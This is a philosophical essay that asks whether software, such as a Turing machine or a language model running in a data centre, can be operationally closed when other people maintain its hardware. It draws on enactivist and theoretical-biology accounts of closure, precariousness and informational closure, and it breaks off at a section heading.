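# Can software be operationally closed when other people maintain its hardware?

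## What operational closure is and how to test for it

A network of processes is operationally closed when every process in it depends on another process in the network and also helps make another one possible. The standard example is a living cell, whose membrane keeps the chemicals of metabolism together while metabolism makes the material that repairs the membrane. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea in the 1970s as part of an account of what makes living things different from other systems.

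Philosophers of mind then took up the idea, especially enactivists, who hold that cognition begins with the activity by which a living body keeps itself alive. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) argue that because such a system has to keep itself from falling apart, events can be good or bad for it. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive and poison kills it, whatever anyone else wants from the bacterium. When a chess program loses, an enactivist would say, it fails by the standards of its programmers and users, but nothing bad has happened to the program. On Di Paolo and Thompson's view, a system without closure has nothing at stake and no perspective of its own. Closure is not enough by itself, however, because they also require the system to regulate itself according to whether its conditions are getting better or worse.

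People build the machines that software runs on, pay for the electricity and replace the failed disks. This dependence alone doesn't rule out operational closure, because many living things also rely on others for machinery they cannot make. Whether software qualifies depends on what kinds of outside help closure allows, and the definitions allow more than the word "closure" suggests.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list seven related notions of closure and complain that writers keep confusing them with feedback loops, self-organization, recursive algorithms and chemical cycles. (Informational closure, which concerns how well one level of description predicts its own future, is a separate concept.) Closure is most often confused with feedback. In a toilet cistern, the water level moves the float and the float controls the water. This is feedback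 without closure, because the water does not keep the float in existence, and the float remains when the cistern is drained.

### Varela's definition and the names that followed

In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela gave two conditions for what he called organizational closure, which he equated with autonomy. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) reproduces them in full. First, the processes must form a network in which they "recursively depend on each other" for their generation and realization. Second, they must together make the system a unity recognizable in the domain where the processes occur. An assembly line fails the first condition because each station depends on the one before it but not on the one after.

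Later books by Maturana and Varela switched to "operational closure", and other writers kept both terms with different meanings. Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), uses "organizational closure" for the circular web of relations that makes the system one thing and "operational closure" for the recurrent activity of that system, so the terms describe roughly the same fact, first as structure and then as activity. Vernon and colleagues, following Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, define the terms differently. They call a system operationally closed if an observer can identify it as self-contained and its surroundings influence it without controlling it. It is organizationally closed if it also produces or constructs itself in some way. Their distinction is more useful for software because it separates two things that a cell combines, processes that sustain one another and a system that makes its own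 parts.

Autopoiesis, literally "self-production", is the special case of operational closure in which a system's processes produce its material components, including the boundary that separates it from everything else, and those components keep the processes running. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis requires unstable parts that the system continually remakes, so it can occur only where things transform one another as molecules do. If they are right, a program that merely changes the states of fixed components is not autopoietic, however complex its loops. It could still be operationally closed, because Varela intended that concept to cover more than cells. He applied it to nervous systems and immune networks, and suggested that it might apply to conversations.

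### Finding out what enables what

Di Paolo and Thompson turn the definition into a procedure. A scientist watches several processes, intervenes on one and notes what happens to the others. If another process stops, the scientist has found an enabling condition, but if it only changes, the intervention has had a contextual effect. In their example of an air-conditioned laboratory, adjusting the thermostat changes the room's temperature, whereas pulling the plug stops temperature regulation altogether.

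For each enabling condition, the scientist draws an arrow from the enabling process to the one that would stop without it. A group of processes on the resulting map is operationally closed if each process has an arrow coming in from another member of the group and an arrow going out to another member. In the cell, one arrow runs from the membrane to metabolism, because without an enclosure the catalysts would drift away and the reactions would slow or stop. Another runs back, because metabolism makes the components that repair the membrane.

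The observer decides which processes to study, and an observer who ignored the membrane would miss the loop. Di Paolo and Thompson deny that this makes closure a matter of taste. Further research may show that the network is larger than first thought, but it does not undo a loop already found.

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2024) defines the arrows more precisely. Process *p* enables process *q* within a given system if *q* would not be happening had *p* not happened. The enabling is direct if the two also overlap in space and time and physically interact. The system matters because whether one process enables another depends partly on what substitutes the surroundings contain. For example, making protein chains in a cell requires ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble them, but chemists can join the same chains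 in a laboratory without ribosomes, so the arrow exists only in the cell.

They also prove two small theorems. The first is that every closed graph contains a cycle. Tracing the arrows backwards from any process can always continue, because each process has an enabler inside the network, and since the network is finite, the path must eventually return to a process it has already passed. The second is that a closed graph with no smaller closed graph inside it is a single cycle.

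Their classification of closed graphs reveals a loophole in the condition that every process has an arrow in and an arrow out. If one cycle enables a second through a one-way chain, every process meets the condition, even though the second cycle contributes nothing to the first. Checking the processes one at a time would therefore pass the whole arrangement as one closed network. The test also has to trace whether the arrows lead back from the second cycle to the first.

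### Precariousness

Closure in this sense is easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of cellular automata, grids of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states around it. When such a grid settles into equilibrium, each cell's state depends on its neighbours' states, so the dependencies form a closed network. Because nothing in this network is at risk of stopping, they add a second condition, precariousness: a process in the network will stop or run down if the network no longer enables it. They call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious.

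The precariousness condition adds something to the requirement that every process be enabled by another member of the network. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that enabling relations hold only in given circumstances, and that removing the network changes those circumstances. Something outside may then take over, and a process that continues on outside support alone was not precarious. For example, plants in a pond may supply the oxygen that fish breathe, with an electric pump that switches on when oxygen runs low. If the plants are removed, the fish go on breathing, so their respiration was never precarious with respect to the pond's own network, however much the plants contributed before.

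This rule allows outside help, provided that the help would not be enough to sustain the process by itself. A leaf needs light to photosynthesize, but light cannot keep photosynthesis going in a dead leaf, so photosynthesis is still precarious even though it depends on light. The test for any supplier is therefore whether its support alone could sustain the process.

A claim that a process is precarious needs to state the period over which the process would run down if nothing sustained it, and Di Paolo and Thompson's definition does not give one. All material processes eventually end, as they concede, and some continue for a while after nothing sustains them. A cell's membrane, for example, remains for a time after the cell dies.

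They think ordinary computational models can approximate autonomy for particular purposes without having it. A programmer can give a simulated cell parameters that decay, but a decay function is a positive feature that something else maintains, whereas in a truly autonomous system whatever does the maintaining can itself fail. A complete model might require a material system whose own processes are closed and precarious. They add that a computer "does not typically work in this way", which leaves open the possibility that an atypical one could.

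Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Their toy example is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Systemic fragility concerns the whole. For example, running into another pattern may destroy a glider. Processual fragility concerns the activities that make up the whole. In the game, a live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies at the next step, so each of the glider's cells would die if the others were removed. Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of any physical system far from equilibrium to run down unless energy flows through it.

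Beer and Di Paolo distinguish the three by which aspects of the system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and so need continual upkeep. In the standard game, the grid and the update rule are hardwired, so gliders don't maintain them and can't wear them out. A program doesn't maintain its machine either, but real machines wear out and someone has to repair them. A program may therefore be fragile as a pattern while other people maintain everything it runs on.

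### Constraints, and closure among them

Mutual enablement also occurs in systems that nobody considers self-maintaining individuals. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it. Water evaporates, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Brown and Vittadello count both as closed over processes, though not necessarily over constraints. Montévil and Mossio distinguish organisms from such cycles in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015) by looking for mutual dependence among constraints, the structures that channel processes, rather than among the processes themselves.

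They define a constraint relative to a process and a time scale. Let A → B be a process in which A turns into B, and let τ be the time scale on which it happens. C is a constraint on that process at τ if the process goes differently under the influence of C than it would without it, and if the aspects of C that make the difference are unchanged by the process at τ.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It greatly speeds up a chemical reaction, and it stays the same on the timescale of the whole reaction, although it binds briefly to the reacting molecule and eventually decays. The molecule it acts on is not a constraint, because the reaction consumes it. The pumps and channels of a cell membrane are constraints on what flows into and out of the cell. An inclined plane is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does nothing to produce or preserve the plane.

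Enzymes and membranes decay, so they depend on something to replace them. A constraint C₁, acting at time scale τ₁, depends on a constraint C₂ if C₂ acts, at time scale τ₂, on a process that produces the features C₁ needs for its role. An enzyme depends on ribosomes and on messenger RNA, the copied instruction that ribosomes translate. Both guide the enzyme's assembly without being used up in it.

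The dependence is direct if no later process on that time scale contributes to the feature. For example, the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the messenger RNA, but their folded shape depends directly on the proteins that act on them last and only indirectly on the RNA.

Montévil and Mossio define a set of constraints as closed when each member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly. What they call strict closure also requires that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. For example, if the enzyme catalyses a step in making membrane lipids, the membrane depends on the enzyme. The enzyme in turn depends on the membrane, which holds ribosomes, RNA and amino acids close enough together for the cell to make more enzyme. Each constrains a process that helps maintain the other. A real cell has a great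 many such loops, and many of them run through the same membrane and ribosomes.

The water cycle does not qualify. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but none of them stays unchanged while it channels the production of the next, and the ground and the sun, which shape the cycle, lie outside it. In the same paper, Montévil and Mossio remark in passing that the components of a computer do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart, whereas the parts of an organism exist only as long as the whole does. This seems right about hardware, but it applies less to a running program, which stops when the machine is taken apart.

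The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that some simple systems that are plainly not alive still have closure of constraints. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define life by closure. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for life, and say that a closed system need not be an organism. The objection also matters little when the question is whether something maintains itself, since a lifeless thing might do so.

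### How much outsiders may supply

None of these definitions requires a closed system to be sealed off from its environment. In Di Paolo and Thompson's example, plants need the sun, which doesn't depend on them. Montévil and Mossio insist that every organism is open to flows of matter and energy. A cell that took in neither would soon be unable to repair itself.

Outsiders may also supply constraints. Montévil and Mossio give an example with five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ maintain one another and form the closed set. C₁ depends on the set but does not help maintain it. C₅ acts on the set from outside, and nothing in the set maintains it. They treat C₅ as part of the surrounding conditions, and its presence does not count against the closure of C₂, C₃ and C₄.

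The definition requires each member to depend on at least one other member, but it doesn't limit how much members may also depend on outsiders.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, on whose work Montévil and Mossio build, set a far stricter standard, under which a system is closed only if it produces all the components that transform things inside it. Taken literally, that may be too strict even for humans. Humans cannot make vitamin B12, which helps certain enzymes work and is not used up in the reaction, so by the definition above it looks more like a working part than like fuel. Either humans fail Rosen's test, or the test must allow some parts to come from outside and set a limit on them.

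Precariousness does not limit how much outside help a closed system can receive. A process that depends on both its own network and outsiders is still precarious as long as the outsiders could not sustain it alone. Anyone who argues that software cannot be closed because engineers do most of the maintenance therefore needs a further premise about how much of the upkeep, or which parts of it, a system must do itself.

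Another problem arises when suppliers depend on what they supply, because the closed network may then include them and be larger than the system one started with. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description, so a part of an organism does not count as closed on its own. They recognize that this rule could also deny closure to individual organisms, since nearly all of them live in mutual dependence with others. Part of their answer is to require that the dependence be direct. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, each side needs the other, but the hunt benefits people's bodies only through further processes. The group is therefore not strictly closed, and each person still counts as a system. It is less clear how well this works for tighter partnerships, and Montévil and Mossio call their treatment preliminary.

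### A test for actual cases

Definitions of this kind are easy to satisfy on paper because anyone can draw a diagram with the required arrows. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) proposes a six-step procedure meant to allow experiments to provide evidence against a claim of closure.

1. State the target: which phenomenon, over what time, at what scale, and where the boundary of the system is supposed to lie.
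2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes they channel, and estimate how long each constraint lasts and how long its renewal takes.
3. Draw the graph of what produces, maintains, repairs or modulates what, and record every dependency that outsiders supply.
4. Disturb each supposed constraint, with controls for general damage, and see whether the target changes as the graph predicts.
5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether processes inside the system restore it, replace it or find a way round it.
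6. Repeat the analysis with other boundaries, other time scales and other ways of dividing the system into parts.

The third step guards against the most common mistake, which is leaving out things the system depends on. A map of cells growing in a laboratory dish makes them look more self-sufficient than they are if it omits the incubator and the person who changes the medium. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend putting such dependencies on the graph "rather than absorbing them into the background". The fifth step assesses how they affect the claim of closure, which is weaker if the system can do without the constraint, cannot regenerate it, or gets it from the experimenter or a host.

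The procedure gives each of the *n* candidate constraints a score between 0 and 1 (e₁, …, eₙ) rather than a yes or no. The score expresses how well the evidence supports three claims: that the constraint matters causally to the target, that the system regenerates it, and that outsiders do not persistently supply it. This test is stricter than Montévil and Mossio's definition, which allows members that outsiders help to maintain. It is still a proposal, and López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves call the programme preliminary. In hard cases, it is useful mostly for the record it requires one to keep.

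Four questions carry the substance of all this into cases as unlike as a virus and a data centre:

1. What are the processes?
2. Do they enable one another?
3. What stops if the rest of the network stops?
4. Does the outside supply raw material and energy, or working parts and repair?

A careless answer to the first question does the most damage because the other answers depend on it. "The software" might mean a stored file, one running copy, or a service with its whole staff, and each involves different processes. For the second question, the arrows must mark conditions without which a process stops, not mere influences, and they must lead back to where they began. The third question tests for precariousness. To answer it, one has to remove the network's support for a process while leaving the outside support on. If the process continues, the network was not what kept it going.

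The fourth question goes beyond the definitions, which let outsiders supply both materials or energy and working parts. It is included because much of the disagreement about software is about the difference between the two. The distinction between inputs and constraints helps answer it. A process uses up its inputs, such as raw material and energy, while a constraint, such as a working part, channels the process and is still there afterwards. A cell, for example, takes in sugar as an input but makes its own ribosomes, which are constraints. Bich and Arnellos recall a related distinction, made by the embryologist Paul Weiss, between the operation of a living system's components and their maintenance. A single supplier can provide both inputs and constraints. A power company supplies energy when it delivers current to a building, and it supplies a working part and the repair when its technician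 replaces a burnt-out transformer there.

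## A thermostat, a Turing machine and a nervous system

If closure concerns only how a system's activities affect one another while it runs, it doesn't matter who repairs the hardware. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) use this idea in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* to argue that an ordinary computer can be operationally closed. Enactivists who call the nervous system closed, they argue, must by the same criteria call some computers closed too. They take no side on whether enactivism is true or whether thinking is computation.

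Enactivists usually deny that computers are autonomous. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) contrasts a cell, an ant colony or a human being with a cash machine, which people outside it determine and control. He says an autonomous system has no inputs or outputs "in the usual sense". Villalobos and Dewhurst find two meanings of "input" in that phrase. An input can be the entry point to a chain of processes that ends in an output, or an instruction that the system obeys. They argue that a computer need not have inputs of either kind.

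### The loop through the tape

They begin with a thermostat made of two parts, a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and a radiator that the strip switches on and off. If the strip is in one house and the radiator is in another, the second house warms up when the first gets cold. Nothing the radiator does reaches the strip, so the system has an entry at the strip and an exit at the radiator.

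With both parts in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air bends the strip, and the strip switches the radiator, so the same parts now form a loop. Following Maturana, Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the air as a second piece of wiring, which carries effects from the radiator back to the strip. Someone who wants a warm room will call the temperature the input and the heating the output, but one could just as well start from the wire and call the strip's signal an output and the radiator its receiver. On their view, inputs and outputs belong to the user's description and not to the circuit. The air next door is still outside the system, although it would become part of the circuit if someone moved the thermostat there.

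They then apply this to a Turing machine, the model of computation that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding a symbol such as 0 or 1. A head reads the symbol in one square, and a control unit follows a rule that depends on that symbol and the unit's current state. Under that rule, the machine may erase or write a symbol, change the unit's state, or move the head along the tape.

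Villalobos and Dewhurst prefer to treat a Turing machine's tape as its environment, whereas textbooks usually treat it as the machine's memory and so as one of its parts. They follow A. J. Wells, who pointed out in 1998 that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The control unit and head correspond to the person with the pencil, and the tape corresponds to the paper. Thompson similarly says that the original computing system was a person with pen and paper, and that it extended beyond the person's skin.

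On this reading the machine has the same loop as the thermostat. Its actions depend on what it reads, and its writing and movement affect what it reads next. If it writes a 1 and later returns to that square, it reads its own 1 and acts on it. To break the loop, an engineer would have to build a machine that reads one tape but writes on and moves along another, so that nothing it did on the second tape affected what it read on the first.

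In a footnote, Villalobos and Dewhurst count the energy, and the suitable temperature and humidity, that a physical Turing machine needs as conditions for the computation, not parts of it. Similarly, a person doing sums needs air, but the air is not a component of the calculation. Villalobos and Dewhurst don't mention repair, but it would presumably go in the same category. If so, an engineer who replaces a worn head affects whether the machine runs, but not whether its loop is closed.

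### Triggering a response and specifying it

Villalobos and Dewhurst use Maturana's idea of structural determinism to deal with inputs as instructions. An outside event only triggers a change in a system, and the system's own structure determines what that change is. Pressing a button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the recorder's structure determines that the result is music. A light touch changes the state of a phone's screen and does nothing to a marble table.

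The same holds for marks on a tape. If the head uses a light sensor, marks too faint for the sensor trigger nothing. A legible 0 may lead one machine to write a 1 and move up the tape, while a machine with different rules leaves the 0 alone and moves down. Since the symbol is the same in both cases, the difference must come from the machines.

A universal Turing machine seems to be a counterexample, because it can imitate any other Turing machine by following a description on its tape. Villalobos and Dewhurst reply that the description has this effect only because of how engineers built the universal machine. The same marks would not work as instructions for another machine.

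If they are right, however, every physical system meets the criterion, including the marble table and Thompson's cash machine. Maturana held that every physical system is structurally determined, and Villalobos and Dewhurst agree. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks this kind of self-determination separates organisms from machines, but it gives no special reason to call a computer autonomous.

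The absence of inputs and outputs may not show much either. In *Biological Autonomy*, Raginsky (2023) recommends Jan Willems's approach to control theory, which describes systems as interconnected without deciding beforehand which variables are inputs and which are outputs. If engineers can describe ordinary equipment this way, its lack of fixed inputs and outputs may reflect the choice of description more than any autonomy. The argument therefore depends mostly on the loop itself.

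### The nervous system as a precedent

The best support for the loop argument is that enactivists already accept something like it for the nervous system. Rubin and colleagues report that Maturana concluded from experiments on vision that perception arises in loops of action and sensing. Neural activity moves the body, the movement changes what the senses pick up, and that change alters neural activity. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) illustrate this with the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that one cannot say whether stimulus or response came first. A person turns towards a light, but the light reached their eyes only because an earlier movement had put them in its path.

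A nervous system's closure differs in kind from a cell's. Signorelli and Meling (2021), in *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness*, locate it in patterns of activity. Neural activity renews a pattern of relations among the nervous system's parts but, unlike metabolism, doesn't produce the parts. The lungs, heart and gut supply what neurons need to stay alive. If enactivists can call neural activity closed despite this help, Villalobos and Dewhurst can ask why depending on a power company should prevent a computation from being closed.

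One difference is that neurons are living cells. The rest of the body supplies them mainly with materials and energy, including glucose and oxygen, and they do much of the repair themselves by rebuilding their own proteins and membranes. A memory chip draws electric current but does not rebuild itself, so someone has to replace it when it fails.

Neural activity also helps keep the rest of the body alive. Circuits in the brainstem drive breathing, and Signorelli and Meling mention others that regulate the body's internal conditions and sleep-wake cycle. If the breathing circuits stop firing and nobody intervenes, breathing stops, and the neurons soon stop working from lack of oxygen. So processes in the nervous system and the rest of the body enable each other. Most programs do nothing comparable for their machines. Villalobos and Dewhurst themselves observe that designers normally keep a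 computer's energy supply independent of its computations, so that a wrong answer does not cut off the power.

Whether the precedent helps software therefore depends on why the nervous system counts as closed. If the loop of sensing and moving is enough, a computer with a similar loop should count too. If the nervous system is closed because it sustains the body that sustains it, most software should not count.

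A patient on a ventilator and a feeding tube makes the choice harder. Machines and nurses now do much of what the patient's neural activity used to do for the body, but the patient's eyes still move, and what the patient sees still changes with those movements. It would be odd to say that the nervous system's activity stopped being closed when doctors connected the ventilator. This favours Villalobos and Dewhurst, since it suggests that activity can be closed even when outsiders provide what it needs to continue.

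But this kind of closure no longer involves self-maintenance, which enactivists thought gave an organism its stakes. On their account, the patient still has stakes because the patient's cells and organs maintain themselves and one another. A computer has no such living body underneath its computation.

### A machine that looks for its own energy

Enactivists also require precariousness, meaning that the processes would run down without the network they belong to. Villalobos and Dewhurst see no obstacle in principle to a physical Turing machine meeting this requirement, since an engineer can make the machine as robust or as fragile as needed, provided it keeps the right computational structure. Fragility alone isn't enough, though, because the machine's computations must also belong to a closed network of enabling conditions.

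They therefore imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes how to find more of it. The machine needs energy to compute and must compute to get energy, so if it searches badly enough for long enough, it stops. Software agents that must earn money to pay for their own computing are in a similar position.

They conclude cautiously that such a machine would have "at least some degree" of precarious autonomy, or something close to it. They add that imagining the machine does not conclusively prove that a computer can be precarious in the full enactivist sense, because enactivists connect precariousness with purposes, norms and individuality, and the paper addresses none of these. They claim only to have suggested that a precarious computer is conceivable.

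The example is better than this modesty implies, at least by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. Computing and energy intake each stop without the other, so they form a closed network. Both are also precarious, as long as nobody is there to refuel the machine. If someone plugged it into the mains, its computations would no longer be precarious, because they would continue even when its search for fuel failed.

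The imagined machine has no means of repair. Its fuel is only an input, whereas an animal's food provides material for new tissue as well as energy. The machine's head, motor and control unit are constraints, and the description includes nothing to replace them when they wear out. The machine would therefore count as operationally closed until its parts failed, but it would not have closure of constraints, because its working parts do not maintain one another.

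### Feedback or closure

"Closed" has a weaker meaning for the thermostat than for the energy-seeking machine. The thermostat's effects only have to form a loop, whereas each of the machine's processes stops without the other.

With the radiator disconnected, the thermostat's strip still bends as the room warms and cools, although it now responds to different temperatures. In Di Paolo and Thompson's terms, this is only a contextual effect, so the thermostat, like the toilet cistern, has feedback but not operational closure.

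Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge that cyberneticists, who studied control in animals and machines, had already described this kind of circularity and called it feedback. They say Maturana added the observation that a closed circuit has no entries or exits. But feedback alone did not satisfy Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who ran the Illinois laboratory where Maturana and Varela were visitors. Rubin and colleagues quote him recalling that early cybernetics, which some people called "thermostat cybernetics", seemed "rather unfascinating" to him compared with circular causality. If a thermostat is operationally closed, the concept no longer distinguishes organisms from the devices that enactivists meant to contrast with them.

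The Turing machine comes somewhat closer to operational closure than the thermostat. If the head cannot read, the control unit has no symbol to act on, so writing and moving stop. In a machine built to start each reading only after the previous move has finished, a jammed motor would also stop the reading. Reading and moving would then enable each other, which is more than feedback.

A pendulum clock meets that standard too. Each swing of the pendulum lets a toothed wheel advance by one tooth, and the wheel gives the pendulum a small push. If the pendulum stops, the wheel locks, and without the wheel the pendulum gradually comes to rest. The two processes enable each other, and neither would continue on outside support alone, yet someone else winds the clock, oils it and replaces its parts. A machine's activities can therefore enable each other even if the machine contributes nothing to its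 own repair, and few enactivists would say that a clock has a point of view.

Much of the nervous system's loop between movement and sensation fails the same test, because it consists of influence, as in the thermostat. A person with paralysed limbs still sees and hears, so losing those movements changes sensation without stopping it. Enactivists can't consistently reject the thermostat for lacking mutual enablement and accept the sensorimotor loop on its own. They can keep the stricter standard if they include breathing, eating and the rest of the body, but then the nervous system is no longer a precedent for software that does nothing for its machine. I think keeping the stricter standard is the better choice, because it preserves the connection between closure and staying alive.

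Villalobos and Ward distinguish two senses of autonomy in Thompson's book: self-government, which involves norms, and circular organization, which does not. They deny that the circular dynamics of sensing and moving are enough to give an organism purposes or make its surroundings good or bad for it. If they are right, showing that a computer is operationally closed would not show that anything matters to it. Enactivists can answer that stakes come from precariousness as well as closure, but then who maintains the machine becomes relevant again.

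### Predicting a program without its hardware

Software is also independent of its hardware in the sense that a programmer can predict what a program will do next without knowing the voltage in every transistor. Informational closure is a precise version of this idea.

The distinction between this and other kinds of closure is old. Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Closed System*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, separates closure to energy, to information and to organization. Rubin and colleagues recount that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described systems open to energy but closed to information and control. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers first introduced information closure to measure how independent an organism is of its environment, and later applied it to levels of description within one system.

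Let Y_t be the state of the software at step t, and let X_t be the full state of the hardware beneath it. The software level is informationally closed if

I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The vertical bar means "given". In words, once someone knows the present state of the software, further detail about the hardware does not help to predict the software's next state. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

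I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t) = H(Y_{t+1} | Y_t) − H(Y_{t+1} | Y_t, X_t).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next software state for someone who knows only the present software state. The second is the uncertainty that remains if that person also knows the hardware state.

Suppose a program flips a single bit at every step. Its memory cell can hold four voltages, of which 0.1 and 0.2 volts count as a 0, and 0.9 and 1.0 volts count as a 1. The next bit is always the opposite of the current one, whichever of the two voltages for that bit the cell holds. The uncertainty about the next bit is therefore zero whether we know only the current bit or the exact voltage too, so the difference between the two uncertainties is zero and the program level is closed.

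Suppose the cell ages and no longer flips from 0.2 volts. Suppose also that the bit is 0 half the time, and that the two low voltages are equally likely when it is. Someone who knows only that the bit is 0 has an even chance of guessing whether it will flip. Measuring the voltage removes this one bit of uncertainty. When the bit is 1, the voltage still adds no information. On average, the voltage adds ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits, so the program level is no longer closed. If a technician replaces the cell, this average returns to zero.

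Rosas and colleagues give the example of a script that runs c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Their formula covers whole histories and futures rather than single steps, as the one above does. They prove that, for the kinds of higher levels they study, informational closure coincides with what they call causal closure, in which every difference that matters to a level's future is available at that level. They propose treating any such level as software-like, whether or not engineers made it.

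One of their examples is a gas whose molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If 10 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability q × 10/40 and rises by one with probability q × 30/40. These probabilities are the same whichever 10 molecules are there. The count is informationally closed, but it does nothing to maintain the molecules or the walls of the container.

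A quantity that never changes passes the test, and so does pure noise. Rosas and colleagues therefore also examine what computation takes place at each level, and class the computation in pure noise as trivial. In 2006, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different refinement, non-trivial informational closure. It requires that the environment carry information about the system's next state, but none beyond what the system's present state already contains. A system that is independent only because it shares no information with its surroundings fails this condition. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) reports the suggestion that the condition may capture an abstract sense in which a system models something. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) proposes an information-based measure of autonomy and finds a close relationship between autonomy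 and memory.

These refinements concern prediction and computation, so they do not show who maintains the hardware. Suppose two computers run the bit-flipping program on identical cells. A technician maintains the first computer, while in the second, each flip also drives a small mechanism that maintains the cell. As long as both cells work properly, the formula gives zero for both computers, although only the second program helps to maintain its hardware. The formula measures what the present hardware adds to a prediction about the software. It does not include the hardware's later condition, so nothing the program does to maintain its hardware can change the result.

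Rosas and colleagues note that theoretical biologists have often regarded causal closure as necessary but not sufficient for living systems to persist. For software, even predictive independence lasts only while the hardware stays within its tolerances. If the program's possible states include "stopped", an engineer who sees a memory cell wearing out can predict a stop that someone who sees only the bits cannot.

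## A language model running in a data centre

Keeping hardware within its tolerances takes constant work, and a public language model does almost none of it. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it combines the text so far with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next token is, then adds one token to the text.

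"The model" can mean the stored weights, which are adjustable numbers, or the computation that uses them, and the two last for different reasons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights, which the company has made public. A copy of the weights stays on a disk whether or not anybody runs the model.

The computation lasts only while chips are working on it, and it involves more than the weights. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights from the "runtime state" that a program needs to execute and the "request state" of the conversations in progress. After a crash, the software it describes, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, restores the weights and the runtime state and reruns each interrupted request.

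| Part | What it does | What keeps it going | If the model stopped computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Determine what the model computes | Disks and backup copies | They would stay on the disks |
| Running computation | Produces the text | All the other parts listed here | – |
| Scheduling and restart software | Starts copies of the model, sends them requests, restarts them after crashes | Its own computers, and engineers who correct it | It would try to restart the model |
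| Chips | Do the arithmetic and hold the weights in memory | Power, cooling and replacement | They would sit idle |
| Power supply | Delivers current | Power stations, transformers and their staff | It would continue |
| Cooling | Carries heat away | Power, pumps and maintenance | It would have less heat to remove |
| Technicians | Find and replace faulty parts | Food, wages and training | They could still repair the machines |
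| Spare parts | Replace what has failed | Factories and suppliers | They would stay on the shelf |

### Arrows back from the computation

Almost every dependency in the table helps keep the computation running. Power and cooling keep the chips working from minute to minute, while technicians and spare parts keep enough of them working over months and years. The chips, the weights and the restart software directly support the computation. None of these would stop if the computation did, except through the loss of the revenue that pays for them.

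The chips do form a loop, however. A large model needs several GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and NVIDIA's engineers typically divide one copy among eight. Each GPU does its share of a step and needs results from the others before it can continue. If the program on one GPU fails, the others can stall, even though their power and cooling are still on. By Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, the eight processes form a closed and precarious network. As in the pendulum clock, the processes keep one another going but do not maintain the parts.

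Engineers treat this mutual dependence as a defect. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run on that many GPUs at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes when every GPU has to wait, which leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. They therefore divided the GPUs into groups that can keep training when another group fails, which raised the share to 80%.

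A group that rejoins after a failure copies the model's latest state directly from GPUs in the surviving groups. The new design thus weakens one kind of closure, in which everything stops together, and adds another, in which the surviving groups restore the data a failed group has lost. The failed group still needs working GPUs to hold that data.

Training also creates a loop between the computation and the weights. A training program compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Each calculation depends on the current weights and produces the next ones. But the weights are not precarious, because a saved copy remains when training ends. The loop usually disappears when the model is in service. In NVIDIA's system, the running program may only read the weights, and an attempt to overwrite them causes a fault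 before any weight changes.

Other software helps look after the chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that warns of coming faults from signs such as changes in temperature. Its design is based on records from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that traces a stalled training run to the server responsible. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it found the right server 97.8% of the time.

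These programs affect the hardware only through the people who act on the warnings. The programs' help is an influence on maintenance rather than an enabling condition, since technicians could find most faults without it, only more slowly. The language model is separate from both programs, and replacing it with a weather simulation would not change how anyone looks after the chips.

### What breaks and who repairs it

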